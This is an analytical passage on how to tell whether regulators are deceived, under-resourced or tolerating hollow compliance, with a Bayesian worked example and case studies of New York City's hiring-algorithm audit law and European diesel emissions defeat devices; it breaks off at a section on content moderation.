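Both sides may have incentives to maintain a shared pretence without actually doing so. Suppose an agency receives several hundred reports a year and finds fault with two. The firms may be complying honestly, they may be deceiving the agency, or the agency may be unable to check what they send. Both sides may also know that the reports have little substance and choose not to raise it. Any of these would explain why the agency finds so few faults, so an investigator needs evidence that distinguishes between them.

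### What to expect under each explanation

| Where to look | Firms comply | Firms deceive the regulator | The regulator cannot check | Both know and leave it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal documents | Firms' working records match their filings, and tests sometimes delay a product | Firms' records contradict their filings; the regulator's files show that it believed them | Regulator's staff ask for experts, money or access and write that they cannot judge the filings | Regulator's files record the faults with no follow-up, or staff avoid writing about them; firms expect no action |
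| Wording of the rule | Precise enough for an outsider to recognise a breach | Precise enough that a firm has to lie to pass | Duties outside the agency's expertise, with little right of access | Vague terms or exemptions that officials keep after learning that they empty the rule |
| Spread of reported results | Some poor results; independent measurements agree | Results cluster just inside the limit; independent measurements are worse | Uneven quality and uncorrected errors, including some that make firms look worse | Results cluster as under deception, but the regulator already has the worse figures |
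| Use of existing powers | Inspections take place and find little | Inspections take place, but firms prepare for them | Few inspections here, though the agency enforces simpler laws | The agency punishes late or missing filings but does not examine their substance |
| Reaction when someone exposes a gap | Firms open their records and the gap proves small | The regulator is surprised and acts against the firms | The regulator admits the gap and accepts help | The regulator plays the gap down, or rewrites the rule to fit what firms already do |

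Some rows rule out less than they seem to. Suppose that a score of 0.80 counts as a pass, and that forty firms report scores between 0.80 and 0.82 while none reports a score between 0.78 and 0.80. Some firms are probably adjusting their measurements or withholding failures, although they may also have improved their products just enough to pass, as the threshold is meant to encourage. In either case, the cluster isn't evidence of what the regulator knows. Nor is evidence that a firm lied. For instance, California's claim that OpenAI misled the public alleges deception but doesn't establish what officials knew.

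The reaction to exposure is often the most informative row, because an agency that has received a list of faults can no longer claim not to know about them. It can still claim that it lacked the money or staff to act on them, so the investigator should check how it used what it had.

Most regimes involve more than one of these. Some firms comply while others lie, and an agency may be unable to check one duty and unwilling to check another. The aim is to find the explanation that accounts for most of the behaviour observed.

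### How much one memo can change

An investigator can combine such evidence using Bayes' rule. They first give each explanation a prior probability, which is how likely it seemed before the evidence came in. For each piece of evidence, they then estimate its likelihood under each explanation, which is the chance of seeing it if that explanation were true. To get an explanation's new probability, they multiply its prior by the likelihood and divide by the sum of these products for all the explanations.

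The numbers below are invented. The first piece of evidence is that the agency has taken no enforcement action in three years. The second is a memo in which the head of enforcement tells the commissioner that most firms' reports do not match what the firms do.

| Explanation | Prior probability | Chance of no enforcement | Probability after no enforcement | Chance of finding the memo | Probability after both |
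|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms comply | 35% | 90% | 36% | 1% | 3% |
| Firms deceive the regulator | 20% | 70% | 16% | 2% | 3% |
| The regulator cannot check | 30% | 90% | 31% | 10% | 26% |
| Both know and leave it alone | 15% | 95% | 16% | 50% | 68% |

Three years without enforcement raise the probability of shared pretence only from 15% to 16%. The new figure is 0.15 × 0.95, or 0.1425, divided by 0.8675, the total for all four rows. The increase is small because inaction is nearly as likely when firms comply or when the agency cannot check.

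The memo raises the probability of shared pretence to 68%. Weak capacity still has a probability of 26%, because an agency can know in general terms that reports are hollow and still be unable to prove a single case. Honest compliance keeps a small probability because the head of enforcement may be mistaken, and deception keeps one because they may have only just found out and be about to act.

An investigator who had full access to the files and found no such memo should also lower the probability of shared pretence, from 16% to 9%. The chance of finding none is 50% under shared pretence and 90% or more under the alternatives. The probability does not fall further because people who share a pretence have good reason not to write it down.

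The result depends heavily on the prior. Someone who began with 5% for shared pretence and 40% for weak capacity would end at 36% for shared pretence after the same evidence, and would still think weak capacity more likely. The result also depends on whether the pieces of evidence are independent. Five newspaper articles about one memo are one piece of evidence, and multiplying by a likelihood for each article would produce unjustified confidence.

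### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates the software that employers use to screen job applicants and candidates for promotion. Since July 2023, an employer that uses such software has had to hire an independent auditor every year to test it for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates that it uses the software. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law.

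The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. If a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 35/50, or 0.7. Under the four-fifths rule, American employment lawyers treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.3 and comply.

Under DCWP's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer judges for itself whether its hiring meets this test, so two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* had objected that the draft rules defined the tools too narrowly. After the final rules came out in April 2023, several clients of one lawyer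 quoted in ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* put their audits aside, reasoning that humans were sufficiently involved in their decisions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that, for covered tools, the rules largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### Why a missing audit did not prove a breach

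*Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers at Cornell University and Data & Society, measured what the law had produced after its first few months. In October and November 2023, 155 students looked for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. After checking the students' findings and asking the employers for corrections, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices, with only 11 employers having published both.

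The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for a situation in which outsiders cannot tell whether the law required a missing document. They therefore did not conclude that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. They list seven possible reasons for a missing document. The employer might not use such a tool, might not know about the law, might have decided that its tool was out of scope, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might have paid for an audit and hidden the result. It might have sent the notice by email or post, or put the documents where nobody could find them. Only some of these are breaches, and an outsider cannot tell which reason applies. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letters, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

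The sample was not typical of the city either. It consisted largely of firms that hire Cornell graduates and was drawn from a list that included employers already known to have posted an audit, which could have raised the count.

The published audits were strikingly favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line. Several said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began looking. The researchers could not establish why, and they say their data are consistent with selective publication but do not prove it.

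An employer with a bad result has a clear motive to withhold it. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum penalty for one continuing violation at $547,500 a year, but posting a ratio of 0.6 could help a plaintiff or a federal agency win a much larger discrimination case. In inspection-game terms, skimping may save the employer more than the fine would cost. If DCWP did not know about the withheld audits, this is deception by omission.

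### What the State Comptroller found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published an audit of DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The fullest account is Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Like DLA Piper, they advise employers on compliance and have a commercial reason to stress that enforcement will get tougher, but their account and DLA Piper's agree on the main findings.

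DCWP reviewed 32 companies that had posted bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. DCWP had therefore missed problems in documents that anyone could read online. The 17 are unproven and several could belong to one company, so the count does not show how many of the 32 were at fault. Because the companies came from published lists of those with audits, the review could not have caught an employer that used a tool but posted nothing.

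Enforcement otherwise depended mainly on complaints, which rarely arrived. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

*Null Compliance* describes the law as giving DCWP no proactive powers of investigation, while the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely used it. Either way, DCWP needed no special power to read the posted audits properly. It did not use the enforcement workbook it had for that purpose, and it largely failed to consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation.

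Six months before the audit came out, then-commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga told the City Council much of this. Mayuga said that the agency was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and had not had a significant number of complaints (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). Mayuga promised to continue "an education-first approach".

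DCWP had lawyers and was willing to sue, so it was not weak across the board, but it gave them little to do under Local Law 144. In 2024 it secured nearly $8 million for workers under other workplace laws, according to citymeetings.nyc's *DCWP's role in worker protection and enforcement of workplace laws* (2025). It also reported filing three large cases against employment agencies in 2025.

In its reply to the Comptroller, it accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints, review audits more thoroughly and consult the technology office. It declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified, though it might look at some of them. It also said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

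### What changed in 2026

In January 2026, Zohran Mamdani took office as mayor and Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over DCWP. Their first priorities were hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, got less attention at first. In May, Council Member Julie Won proposed an AI oversight office inside DCWP. Supporters presented it as a response to gaps in enforcing the hiring law, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026). The New York City Council also passed *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

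By autumn AI had become a higher priority. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine had set out a strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws. In November, the law firm WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) told clients that DCWP had more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making was among its targets. It advised them to inventory their automated hiring tools. No penalty under Local Law 144 appears to have been publicly announced in 2026, although an investigation can run for months before outsiders hear of it.

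### The explanation that fits best

Weak capacity best explains DCWP's conduct during the period the Comptroller examined. DCWP reviewed 32 audits and overlooked faults in public documents, which suggests that it did not know how to read them. The commissioner also publicly admitted the lack of expertise, which an official keeping up a pretence would have had reason to hide. But part of the weakness was DCWP's own choice, because it treated the law as a low priority. Lack of money does not explain why staff left a workbook unopened or seldom asked another city office for help.

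Honest compliance cannot explain the whole pattern, given the Comptroller's findings and the auditors' statements that clients withheld results. Many employers may still have complied honestly, since nobody knows how many the law covered. Some employers probably deceived the city by withholding audits, and others used the narrow definition to stay outside the law's scope, which may have been legal.

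The case for shared pretence rests mostly on DCWP's reply in December 2025. From then on, DCWP knew of specific potential violations, declined to investigate them fully, and still maintained that there was no evidence of a widespread problem. This resembles Glaser and Strauss's suspicion context, though DCWP did not seem eager to find out whether the suspicion was right. DCWP's conduct falls short of shared pretence because there is no sign that it believed the violations were real, or that employers knew what it believed. There were also too few filings to sustain a pretence, since DCWP could hardly present 18 audits as proof that hiring software in New York was fair.

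This verdict would change if an internal record showed that DCWP staff knew of particular employers that had withheld audits and decided not to pursue them. Inaction under the new leadership would also change it. Levine has the Comptroller's findings, a larger budget and subpoena power, so if 2027 passes without serious work on the law, lack of capacity will be a much less convincing explanation.

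### Errors that produce a false diagnosis

An agency that says nothing about a hollow report has not necessarily consented to it, though people often assume so. The agency may not have opened the report, may be building a case, or may have lawyers who forbid comment. DCWP made a similar mistake when it took the small number of complaints as a sign that little was wrong. Job seekers rejected by a tool may never learn that it existed, and most of the Comptroller's test complaints never reached DCWP.

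Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. Data & Society's objection to the definition now looks like an accurate prediction, but DCWP was also hearing from businesses, auditors and civil rights groups, and in 2023 it could not know whose prediction would prove right. An investigator should put the documents in date order, read each alongside the others the official received that month, and ask how many similar warnings proved wrong. Judging what European authorities knew about diesel cars before the 2015 scandal requires the same care.

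Another error is to treat one official's knowledge as the agency's. In the worked example, the head of enforcement wrote to the commissioner, and both could have acted. If a junior analyst had written the memo and nobody senior had read it, the memo would be weaker evidence of shared pretence. An overstretched agency could easily produce such a memo, so the probability of finding one under weak capacity might be 30% instead of 10%. The probability of shared pretence would then fall from 68% to 45%. The distribution list, the replies and the minutes of the next meeting can matter more than the memo itself because they can show who knew about it.

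Finally, a regulator may have good reasons not to punish. When a law is new and its terms are unclear, warnings and advice can achieve more than fines, and an agency with ten inspectors cannot pursue every breach. Forbearance is easiest to defend when the agency announces it, sets an end date, records the faults it finds, and does not cite the firms' paperwork as proof of compliance. DCWP did announce its education-first approach. But by the time of Mayuga's testimony, the law had been in force for almost two years, the approach had no stated end date, and DCWP was missing most of the faults and so had no record of them.

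## Comparing an official test with real use: car emissions

European car regulators had much more evidence than New York's DCWP. They had an official test result for every model on sale and, years before the diesel scandal of 2015, road measurements that did not match those results. The in-use gap is the difference between a product's result in an official test and its performance in ordinary use. Anyone who can measure a product both ways can calculate the gap without the manufacturer's help, but they need more evidence to explain it and to show who knew about it.

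### How a diesel car passed

Before a manufacturer can sell a mass-produced car in the European Union, a national authority must certify that an example of the model meets the EU's technical rules. This certification, called type approval, is valid in every member state. The manufacturer then issues a certificate of conformity with each car. The most detailed recent account of the system is the judgment in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others* (Cockerill, 2026), in which an English judge had to decide what the rules required of diesel cars made between about 2009 and 2018.

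The dispute concerned nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that damage health and form in hot, oxygen-rich combustion. The limit for a diesel passenger car was 180 milligrams per kilometre under the Euro 5 standard and 80 under Euro 6. The official test was the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), which the EU began to replace in 2017. A technician drove the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds for 1,180 seconds (just under 20 minutes). The first 13 minutes repeated one slow urban pattern four times, and the rest imitated faster roads, briefly reaching a maximum of 120 km/h. The hardest acceleration was 0.833 metres per second squared, at which a car would take 33 seconds to reach 100 km/h from a standstill. Before the test, the car stood for at least six hours in a room at 20 to 30°C.

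The rules gave manufacturers some leeway. One of three results could exceed the limit by up to 10% if the average stayed below it, so a Euro 6 car with results of 88, 75 and 75 would pass. The authority adjusted the results for ageing and the periodic cleaning of the soot filter, partly using data from the manufacturer. Manufacturers also hired the testing companies, and some tests took place in the manufacturers' own laboratories. The European Parliament's *Inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017) concluded that national authorities should have considered the conflicts of interest this could create.

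### Recognising the test or tuning to it

A car's engine control unit is a computer that adjusts the engine many times a second, using readings such as temperature, speed and air pressure. It controls exhaust gas recirculation, which feeds some of the exhaust back into the engine. The exhaust contains little oxygen, so the fuel burns at a lower temperature and forms less NOx. But recirculation also produces more soot and uses more fuel, and too much makes combustion unstable. A manufacturer therefore has reasons to use a lot of recirculation during a NOx test and less at other times.

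Because the NEDC was so predictable, the computer could be set up to do this in several ways.

| Design | What the computer senses | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen's two modes | Whether the drive follows the path of the test | Recirculation falls within seconds of a departure from the path |
| Timer, reportedly used by another manufacturer | Time since the engine started | Recirculation falls sharply after 22 minutes, when the test is over |
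| Temperature window | Air temperature | Recirculation falls in weather colder or hotter than the chosen range |
| Mercedes coolant device | Air and oil temperature, engine load and speed | The engine stays cool for longer, which delays cuts in recirculation |
| Peugeot-Citroën split injection | Seven readings that together match the fast part of the test | The engine injects fuel in a way that forms less NOx |

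The last two descriptions are based on the allegations of the car owners who sued, and Cockerill found that both designs were defeat devices. EU law defines a defeat device as a design element that senses such readings and makes emission controls less effective in normal use, though courts disagree about how much this definition covers.

Only Volkswagen's software compared the whole drive with the test. A temperature window works without detecting a test, because it responds to 10°C in the same way on the road and in the laboratory, but the laboratory is never that cold. The exact boundary can be a clue to the designer's intentions. Air entering the engine during the NEDC was never colder than 17°C, and in the owners' summary of the sample cars, one Renault and two Nissans began to reduce recirculation below exactly 17°C. This resembles a cluster of reported scores just above a pass mark.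 It doesn't prove cheating, since engineers start with the test conditions and work outwards, and they have to set the boundary somewhere.

Manufacturers also had honest reasons to reduce recirculation. Experts on both sides of the English case accepted that very cold or hot weather requires reducing it. Renault recorded about 6,000 incidents a month involving the recirculation systems of its earlier cars between 2003 and 2007, and some of its diesels lost power or caught fire because of clogged soot filters. The Parliament's inquiry nevertheless concluded that some manufacturers chose technology that met the limits only in the laboratory for economic reasons, not technical ones.

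### Calculating the gap and splitting it up

French investigators tested cars from a manufacturer that the EU's Court of Justice did not name. Cockerill infers that the cars were of the type at the centre of the Volkswagen scandal. Some emitted up to 3.6 times their approval figures for NOx. If such a car had an approval figure of 180 milligrams per kilometre, the Euro 5 limit, then at 3.6 times that figure it would emit 648. The in-use gap would be 468 milligrams per kilometre, or 260% of the official result.

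The French expert also estimated what would have happened if the recirculation valve had worked in traffic as it did in the test. NOx would have been about 50% lower, especially in towns, while carbon monoxide, unburned fuel and carbon dioxide would have been about 5% higher. Halving 648 milligrams gives 324, so the valve's different behaviour accounts for 324 of the 468 milligrams in the gap, or 69%. The other 144 would have remained anyway, because real driving is harder on an engine. These figures are rough because 3.6 was the highest ratio found, and the 50% is approximate and applies to a different mix of driving.

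The second step matters more than the first for anyone alleging misconduct. A ratio of 3.6 shows that the certificate is a poor guide to the car's emissions. To show how much of the gap was deliberate, an investigator has to run the car in ordinary conditions with its test behaviour switched on, or in the test with that behaviour switched off.

Engineers in the English case thought a single laboratory result could be 10% too high or too low, so two identical tests of the same car might differ by about 20%. A small gap, such as a car emitting 15% more on the road than in one laboratory test, may therefore be only measurement error.

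An in-use test can also miss a gap if it does not cover the conditions in which the product behaves differently. For the English trial, laboratories drove 20 sample cars on British roads in the spring of 2025, when the temperature never fell below about 8°C. Some of the disputed settings reduced recirculation only in colder weather, so the road tests could not show their effect. The engineers also ran some tests in refrigerated chambers, but none of the tests, on the road or in the chambers, activated a setting that responded to low air pressure at high altitude.

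### What European authorities knew before 2015

Legislators knew in the 1990s that software could recognise an emissions test. Lange, the member of the European Parliament who drafted the first EU ban on defeat devices, told the Parliament's inquiry in 2016 that truck manufacturers in the United States, including Volvo and Renault, had used such software to get around American rules. His recollection is not entirely reliable, because he also mentioned American cases against Honda and Ford in 1998, which cannot have prompted an amendment that appeared in a March 1997 report. But the EU definition of a defeat device is nearly identical to the American one, which supports the main point that Europeans had American experience in mind.

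The same parliamentary committee predicted that manufacturers would "of course design their vehicles to meet the test cycle", and that some cars would pollute far more in the cold than in the test. The committee was mainly concerned with catalysts in petrol cars, so it did not foresee the diesel problem specifically. In 2007, when the EU adopted the Euro 5 and Euro 6 limits, legislators wrote in the regulation's preamble that the test might need revising so that real emissions matched approved ones. They also suggested that the European Commission, the EU's executive, consider portable measuring equipment.

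The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, issued two reports, in 2011 and 2013, that discussed a road test and noted that it would help to prevent defeat devices. In its *Follow up to the European Parliament resolution of 4 April 2017*, the Commission responded to criticism that it should have reacted sooner. It said that the reports were public and contained no specific concerns or concrete evidence about defeat devices.

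That defence is partly reasonable. A competent report on emissions testing would probably mention the risk of cheating whether or not anyone was cheating, so the mention is weak evidence that officials suspected a particular company. A measurement showing that one model's emissions jumped when the car departed from the test pattern would have been much stronger evidence. The Parliament's inquiry also found that people did not generally suspect defeat devices in cars made in the EU.

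The Commission cannot make the same defence about the gap itself. In the same reply, it wrote that the discrepancy between road and laboratory emissions "has been known for several years", and told member states that they could not use it as an excuse for dirty air. The Commission had set up a working group on road testing in January 2011, but the responsible committee of national representatives did not approve a road test until 28 October 2015, the month after the Volkswagen scandal broke.

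The inquiry blamed both levels of government for the delay. It said the Commission "lacked the political will" to act on high NOx emissions and should have pushed the working group towards portable equipment sooner. It also said the member states' failure to take an active part in the group was maladministration. Most member states had not run extra tests to find out why laboratory and road results differed so much, and the inquiry concluded that they had broken their legal duty to enforce the ban on defeat devices.

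In these findings, politicians were judging other institutions, and the Parliament had itself helped to pass the 2007 regulation, whose preamble treated the test as provisional. But the Commission's later actions partly support the criticism of member states. In December 2016 it began legal proceedings against seven of them, including Germany and the United Kingdom, for disregarding the type-approval rules, and against Italy in May 2017.

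### Why an American agency acted first

Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University measured car emissions in real driving and found the discrepancy that exposed Volkswagen. An investigation followed in 2014. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a notice of violation to Volkswagen companies under the Clean Air Act. Carder later appeared in the English litigation as an expert for the owners suing Ford.

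The American and European systems gave officials different incentives. The EPA could enforce one federal law throughout the country. In Europe, the authority that approved a model was responsible for correcting it, and a manufacturer could apply to a different authority for its next model. An authority known for asking difficult questions might therefore lose applicants without making the air much cleaner. In the terms of the inspection game, a European authority had more to lose (b) and less to gain (g) from acting on a finding. Some authorities also answered to governments with large car industries to protect. These incentives would help explain the European authorities' caution, but the evidence does not establish exactly why the EPA acted when they had not, or prove that any official held back for these reasons.

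The EPA also had experience with defeat devices, having identified the need to ban them by 1972 and pursued truck manufacturers in the 1990s. Europe copied the American definition, but until May 2016 it did not require car manufacturers seeking approval to describe how their software controlled emissions, although truck manufacturers already had to. European officials would have had to look for defeat devices in cars without that description, and the Parliament's inquiry found that some authorities were short of expertise and money.

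American officials did not discover the discrepancy by routine inspection either. University researchers supplied the road measurements. Similar measurements existed in Europe, and the main difference was that in the United States an authority with the power to penalise the manufacturer followed them up.

### What the English High Court decided in 2026

About 1.6 million owners sued manufacturers in England, alleging that their cars contained illegal defeat devices. Nobody claimed that the cars had Volkswagen's device, which another English judge had already found unlawful. The trial covered 20 sample cars from Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan. Cockerill gave judgment on 10 July 2026.

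Both sides agreed that these cars did not have to meet the NOx limits outside the official test. A manufacturer had to pass the test and could not install prohibited defeat devices, but it did not have to do better than the test required or use the best technology available. A gap between test and on-road emissions, however large, was therefore not a breach in itself.

The dispute was over what counted as a defeat device. The owners argued that emission controls had to work more or less the same on the road as in the test, with narrow exceptions for safety and starting the engine. Some manufacturers argued that the law prohibited only software that recognised the test. The judge, Cockerill, largely agreed with the manufacturers. In the judge's interpretation, a defeat device senses one or more features of the test, including the limits of the test conditions, and is meant to make emission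 controls work better when it senses the test than at other times.

Most of the allegations failed. The High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), an official summary of the judgment, highlights two adverse findings, on the Mercedes coolant device and Peugeot-Citroën's split injection. The evidence showed that split injection made emission controls less effective, but did not show this for the Mercedes device, which Mercedes had removed in an update in December 2015. The court noted that a broader definition would have covered more devices, including some in each lead manufacturer's cars.

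The EU's Court of Justice had adopted a broader definition. In 2022 it held that a Volkswagen engine had a defeat device because its exhaust recirculation worked fully only between 15 and 33°C and below 1,000 metres, and people in the EU normally drive in colder places and at higher altitudes. English courts may consider EU judgments made after 2020 but are not bound by them. Cockerill thought that departing from them needed good reasons, because Britain had kept the same wording, and found several such reasons in the 2022 judgment. A national court had wrongly told the EU judges that diesel cars had to pass a test at −7°C. The parties had also conceded what normal driving conditions were, while the English parties had spent days disputing this with expert evidence. The court's reasoning also seemed to treat the limits as applying outside the test.

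The two approaches can give opposite answers for the same car. If the question had mattered, Cockerill would have defined normal driving as 3 to 30°C and up to about 600 metres above sea level. A German court in Schleswig-Holstein had used a range of −15 to 40°C. An emission control that switches off at 0°C therefore does so in normal driving by the German definition, but not by the English one. The English judge decided what the law prohibited, not how much the cars emitted on the road, so the judgment is not evidence that they were clean.

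The judgment is not final. Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026) reports that on 8 October 2026 Cockerill refused the owners permission to appeal and said they would have to ask the Court of Appeal directly. Their lawyers intend to do so, according to Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026), and the Court of Appeal appears not to have published a decision by early December. Mercedes said in July that it might appeal against the finding on its coolant device, according to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026). The court had scheduled a trial on compensation for October. Mercedes has argued that it owes customers nothing because they lost nothing, according to Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*.

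### Deception inside a tolerated gap

Volkswagen deceived its regulators. Its cars switched to a separate mode for the test and would have failed otherwise, and the Parliament's inquiry found that officials did not generally suspect such software was in use. The EPA acted against the company once it had identified the software, as we would expect if the agency had been deceived.

The wider gap between laboratory and road emissions is harder to classify. Manufacturers met the visible requirement without achieving the low emissions it was meant to indicate, so performative compliance was widespread. It was also widely recognised, since both manufacturers and the authorities knew that the laboratory result was a poor guide to emissions on the road. This was close to common knowledge, because legislators had described the problem in a published regulation and the Commission's scientists had measured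 it in public reports.

This was a shared pretence only if the regulators also left it unchallenged. The Commission does not quite fit, because it said openly that the test needed replacing and had a group working on a replacement from 2011. The reform was slow, but it still challenged the test. Member states fit better. They issued the certificates and took little part in the reform, and most did not investigate the discrepancy.

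Regulators' behaviour after 2015 is more revealing, because they could no longer say they had not looked. British, German and French authorities tested a range of cars. The British found no other software like Volkswagen's, but many cars far exceeded the emissions limits on the road. Manufacturers mostly said this was necessary to protect engine components. By March 2017, according to the European Parliament's inquiry, member states had imposed no financial or legal penalties on manufacturers and had withdrawn no approvals. Recalls were voluntary. The German authority approved a software update to replace Volkswagen's two modes, but in 2023 a German court held that the update contained another prohibited defeat device, a temperature window.

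Some of this has an innocent explanation. The limits did not apply on the road, and a German government commission had complained that the EU rules were too unclear for authorities to tell lawful devices from unlawful ones. An official who doubted that a penalty would survive in court might reasonably have preferred a voluntary recall, and the English judgment suggests that such doubts were not absurd. Shared pretence is a plausible description of some national authorities, but proving it would take internal records showing that officials accepted that particular devices were illegal and chose not to act against them.

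The tolerated gap also made the deception harder to find. Suppose cars not built to cheat typically emit 1.2 times their official figure on the road. A car that emits four times its figure then stands out. But if ordinary cars emit three to five times their official figures because manufacturers tune them to the test, a car built to cheat that emits four times its figure looks normal. Officials who accept a large gap as harmless therefore lose one of their best ways to detect fraud, even if they would act on any fraud they found.

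### What the certificates could still tell a reader

A pass in the NEDC showed that the car's equipment could keep NOx below the limit in at least one set of conditions. If the same car did badly on the road, its equipment was capable of more than it did there, which is a reason to ask how the manufacturer had chosen to run it. The Parliament's inquiry went further and concluded that the technology available when each limit took effect could have met that limit in real driving.

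Certificates also recorded the corrections for ageing and filter cleaning. Manufacturers had argued that more exhaust recirculation would clog and wear out parts. After 2015 they issued software updates that used more recirculation in a wider range of conditions, but they left those corrections unchanged. The owners in the English case argued that this showed the risk of wear to be small. Their argument compared what a company had told the authority about the same engine at two different times, which required no secret documents. An auditor in another industry could make the same kind of comparison.

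Carbon dioxide figures remained informative about how cars rank against each other. The EU sets targets for the average emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, and buyers use the figures to compare models. If every car emits 15% more on the road than in the laboratory, two cars certified at 100 and 120 grams per kilometre emit 115 and 138 on the road. Their ranking is unchanged, and a regulator can correct the certified figures by adding 15%.

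The correction fails if the gap changes. If the official average falls from 150 to 120 grams while the gap grows from 10% to 40%, real emissions rise from 165 to 168 grams, and the certificates record a 20% improvement that did not happen. In its 2017 reply, the Commission accepted that no laboratory test could completely remove the gap for carbon dioxide and said that the priority was to keep it constant. That aim is sensible, but someone has to keep measuring the gap for it to work.

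### The repairs and the gap that remains

The EU replaced the old laboratory cycle with a more demanding one, the WLTC, and added a road test called Real Driving Emissions (RDE).

| | Old laboratory cycle (NEDC) | New laboratory cycle (WLTC) | Road test (RDE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 20 minutes | 30 minutes | 90 to 120 minutes |
| Distance | 11 km | 23 km | At least 16 km each of urban, rural and motorway driving |
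| Average speed | 32.5 km/h | 46.5 km/h | Depends on traffic; 15 to 40 km/h in the urban part |
| Top speed | 120 km/h | 131 km/h | Normally up to 145 km/h |
| Hardest acceleration | 0.83 m/s² | 1.58 m/s² | Depends on traffic and driver |
| Temperature | 20 to 30°C | About 23°C | A wider range than in the NEDC |
| Exact speeds known in advance | Yes | Yes | No |

The road test uses portable equipment attached to the exhaust. Authorities began to collect results in April 2016, and from September 2017 manufacturers had to supply them for new models. The test makes Volkswagen's method much harder to use because there is no fixed driving pattern for software to detect. It does less to prevent tuning because it also limits temperature, speed and the mix of roads, and a manufacturer could still design a car to perform worse just outside those limits.

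In the road test, a car may also emit up to a set multiple of the laboratory limit, called a conformity factor. With a factor of 1.5, a Euro 6 diesel could emit 120 milligrams of NOx per kilometre on the road instead of 80. The factor allows for errors in the portable equipment and gave manufacturers time to adapt. Cockerill accepted that even without cheating, a car usually emits more on the road than in the laboratory, so some allowance is fair. But a generous allowance makes part of the old gap legal. The Parliament asked for a lower factor, and the Commission promised to review it every year as the equipment improved. The factors have since become stricter.

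Other reforms gave officials more information and more ways to test cars. Since May 2016 manufacturers applying for approval have had to describe their normal emission strategy and any departures from it. Since July 2017 they have also had to declare that the car has no prohibited defeat devices, and a false declaration is easier to challenge than silence. Commission guidance from January 2017 introduced surprise tests that manufacturers could not prepare for. The Commission also planned to let independent testers check cars already on the road. Detection would then no longer depend entirely on the authority that had approved the car.

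Under the rules for the next standard, Euro 7, a manufacturer may leave a special emission strategy out of its detailed documentation if emissions stay within the limits while the strategy is active, or on other possible grounds. This gives manufacturers a reason to meet the limits in more conditions, because they have less to explain when they do.

Official carbon dioxide figures still come mainly from laboratory tests. The gap between these figures and real use can be especially large for plug-in hybrids, which have a combustion engine and a battery that the driver can charge, because their official fuel consumption depends on an assumption about how often people drive on electricity. Suppose a hybrid uses 6 litres of fuel per 100 kilometres on its engine and none on its battery. If the official calculation assumes that the battery covers 80% of the distance, the certificate will show 1.2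 litres. A driver who rarely charges the car and covers only 30% of the distance on electricity will use 4.2 litres, or 3.5 times as much. This can happen even if the manufacturer has not manipulated the software, and a more realistic driving cycle would not help, because the error lies in the assumption about charging.

For this kind of gap, the better remedy is to record what cars use. In 2017 the Commission proposed to monitor the carbon dioxide gap with fuel consumption data recorded on board the car. Such data cover all weather and all drivers, and with enough cars officials can use them to correct the assumption about charging. A fuel meter would not have exposed Volkswagen, however. The French expert estimated that the cars would have emitted about 5% more carbon dioxide if the recirculation valve had worked as it did in the test, so a fuel meter would have shown slightly lower consumption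 in the cheating mode.

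## Reading reports that cannot easily be checked: content moderation

Anyone who doubts a car's emissions certificate can rent the car and measure its exhaust. Outsiders have no equivalent test for content moderation, the work of finding posts that break the law or a platform's rules and removing or restricting them. They can see some of the posts a company left up, but not the ones it took down, and they rarely know the total number of posts. Officials therefore depend heavily on what the companies report.

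### The number missing from a removal count

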